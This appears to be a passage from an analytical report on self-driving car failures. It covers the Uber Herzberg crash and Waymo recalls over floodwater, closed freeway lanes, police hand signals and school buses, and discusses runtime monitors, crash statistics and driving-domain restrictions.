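| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 28 metres. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

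The changing labels also affected how the software predicted Herzberg's path. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but stopped using them whenever the label changed. It then treated Herzberg as a new object with no known speed and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to give a speed, the software assumed that anything labelled a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, more than the width of a lane, so her positions alone would have shown that she was crossing.

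The software identified a dangerous situation 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The car began a controlled slowdown and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, and it hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed to roughly 28 km/h, though the car would still have hit her.

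The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. It later removed the one-second delay.

The investigation found evidence of two of the three kinds of failure. The software failed to recognise a pedestrian, and it also mishandled its justified uncertainty. "Other" and "unknown" were reasonable labels for an object it could not identify, and the repeated switching between labels was a kind of inconsistency that some runtime monitors check for. The software could have kept the object's past positions and discarded only the uncertain label.

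### Floodwater that the car detected

In the clearest case of mishandled uncertainty, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit on 20 April 2026. Waymo wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles that might do the same on faster roads.

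Slowing down for floodwater helps only if the car then stops or turns away. Waymo did not identify in its filing which component detected the water. It might have been a detector trained on floods, so the case is weak evidence that novelty detection works on the road. The case does show that a car can detect a hazard correctly and still not respond safely.

Waymo's recall timeline starts with this event, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April. Waymo introduced the recall's restrictions only after the later case.

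### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes are harder to classify. The table combines incidents from two recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers those from April and May. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) report the autumn incidents from recall 26E086.

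| Date in 2026 | Entries | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction |

The April entries were recognition failures, since Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognise the signs. For May, it wrote that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. If a car recognised the zone but ranked another hazard above it, a better detector would not have helped. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merging lanes. This might mean the software was switching between plans,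 but it is one person's impression and does not show that a monitor raised an alarm.

Waymo stopped freeway driving after the May entries and began a software update on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also allowed more use of remote assistance. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, but the problem had recurred by the autumn.

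On 6 November, Waymo updated the software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted by Wilkins. The phrase could refer to a change in route planning or to better recognition. On 9 November, three more cars entered a coned-off freeway section, so the update had not solved the problem. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. It is unclear whether this was a separate event or the same one with a different date. An entry on 5 November would have come before the update, so it would not be evidence that the update failed.

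At least 15 of the 24 entries in the table date from three days. All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one car misreads a road closure, the next may misread it too. This is a common-cause failure across vehicles. An operator can limit it by keeping the whole fleet away from the location as soon as the first car fails there, even before engineers know why.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman, quoted by Rivers, called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries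 from these incidents.

On 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. Wilkins quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The article attributes this wording to the DMV but links to the federal recall report, so its source is unclear. The wording covers both recognition and response, so it can't be used to determine which one failed in each entry.

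### Officers, patrol cars and school buses

Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then briefly had its view of the officer blocked. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo completed the software update for this problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

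The car had evidently recognised the officer and responded to the signal. It probably misinterpreted the signal, since an instruction to wait still applies when a van hides the person who gave it. To follow the instruction, the software has to remember it until the officer changes it or someone else takes charge. As in the Herzberg crash, the software needed information from a few seconds earlier. Waymo did not specify in its public description whether the software forgot the instruction or wrongly judged that it had ended.

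Waymo's recall over school buses follows a similar pattern. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo wrote that its cars could stop or slow to a stop for a school bus, then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had detected the bus, so flagging it as an unfamiliar object would not have helped. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

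The incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco is a stronger example of a car missing what a situation meant. California's highway police were carrying out a traffic break. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, by Hogan, explains that this is when a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes with its lights on to hold back the vehicles behind it. A Waymo tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The patrol car, its lights and the road were all ordinary things to detect. Hogan slowed down on first encountering a traffic break, without knowing what it was, because an officer swerving with lights on probably did not want anyone to pass.

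### Why cones and hand signals may raise no alarm

Waymo's filings on the freeway entries include no monitor readings, so any explanation has to start from how detectors work. A pixel-level detector scores how unfamiliar each part of an image looks. If the perception network has a class for cones, the detector scores both the cones and the asphalt between them as familiar. Without that class, it may flag every cone but will still score the asphalt as ordinary road. The planning software then has small obstacles to avoid and an apparently free lane behind them. If the cones stand 15 metres apart, a car five metres long can drive between them without touching any.

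Whether cones mark a closure depends on how they are arranged. A row slanting across a lane means traffic must merge, while the same cones stacked on the verge mean nothing to a driver. To tell the two apart, the software has to relate objects that may be 50 metres apart and connect them with signs the car passed earlier. A detector that marked every cone would score well on a pixel-based test, even if the car then drove into the closure.

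An officer's raised palm poses a similar problem. A segmentation network can correctly label every pixel of the officer as "person", and a person in a street is a familiar sight. The officer's pose, uniform and arm movement convey the instruction, which may override a green light. Once a vehicle hides the officer, a single camera frame shows only an ordinary intersection.

Even a perfect model-scope monitor would raise no alarm here, because the perception network's output is correct for the task its developers gave it. If that task had included reporting lane closures or instructions, missing one would count as a wrong output. Developers can therefore extend the required output to include the meanings they know about. For meanings they don't know about, they need a check on the planned path, such as whether anything at all in the scene makes it unsafe.

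Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify planned closures in advance, so that a fixed rule can keep cars away even if the cameras miss a sign. This requires accurate, up-to-date records of roadworks, and it cannot cover a police traffic break that begins a minute before the car arrives.

### What the crash comparisons can settle

Waymo calls the two November recalls standard steps in refining its technology and says its cars reduce injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers. Rivers cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Human drivers get distracted, speed and drive drunk, so this result is important if it compares driving on similar roads in similar conditions. A list of recalls cannot refute the figure because it doesn't include a crash rate.

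The crash comparison cannot show that Waymo handles closed lanes well either. The 11 autumn entries caused no collisions, so they would not appear in crash figures. Eleven entries without a collision are also too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if the entries were independent, the 95% confidence limit would allow a collision risk of up to 24% per entry. Entries by several cars into the same closure are not independent, so the evidence is weaker still.

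A direct comparison would need data on how often human drivers enter a closed lane when they encounter one, and how often they hit someone there. Waymo could have a much lower crash rate overall and still make this mistake more often. Some more serious cases are also unresolved, including a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, which NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

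### Restricting where the cars may drive

An operator can keep a car out of situations that require a skill it lacks. After the April flood, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes. In a later letter, NHTSA described the permanent remedy as still under development and asked Waymo for an amended report.

The freeway restriction works the same way. Waymo's pause affected freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The state's restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

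This restriction is a sound response to situations the car cannot handle because it does not depend on the perception system that failed. A car can check its position on a map far more reliably than it can interpret an unusual row of cones. But the restriction also rules out trips the car would have handled well. Suppose one freeway trip in 10,000 would lead into a closed lane. A complete ban then prevents 9,999 uneventful trips for each dangerous one, so it is worthwhile only if keeping one car out of a closed lane matters about 10,000 times as much as losing one trip. That may be a reasonable judgement when road workers are on foot in the lane and most passengers can take a slower route.

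Restrictions work best for hazards tied to a place or a forecast. Even so, several Waymos got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco in November, although the April recall concerned faster roads and may not have applied to those streets. Intersections under police control are harder to exclude because an accident or a power cut can create one anywhere. Hogan adds that an officer might direct a robotaxi onto a freeway it is not allowed to use. The car would then have to disobey the officer or leave its ODD, so it needs a safe way to stop and ask for help.

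Lifting a restriction requires evidence that the cars now have the skill they lacked. If they used to enter one closure in 1,000, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 independent closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Some of these encounters could take place on test tracks or with safety drivers, but the closures would have to vary in layout, lighting and signs.
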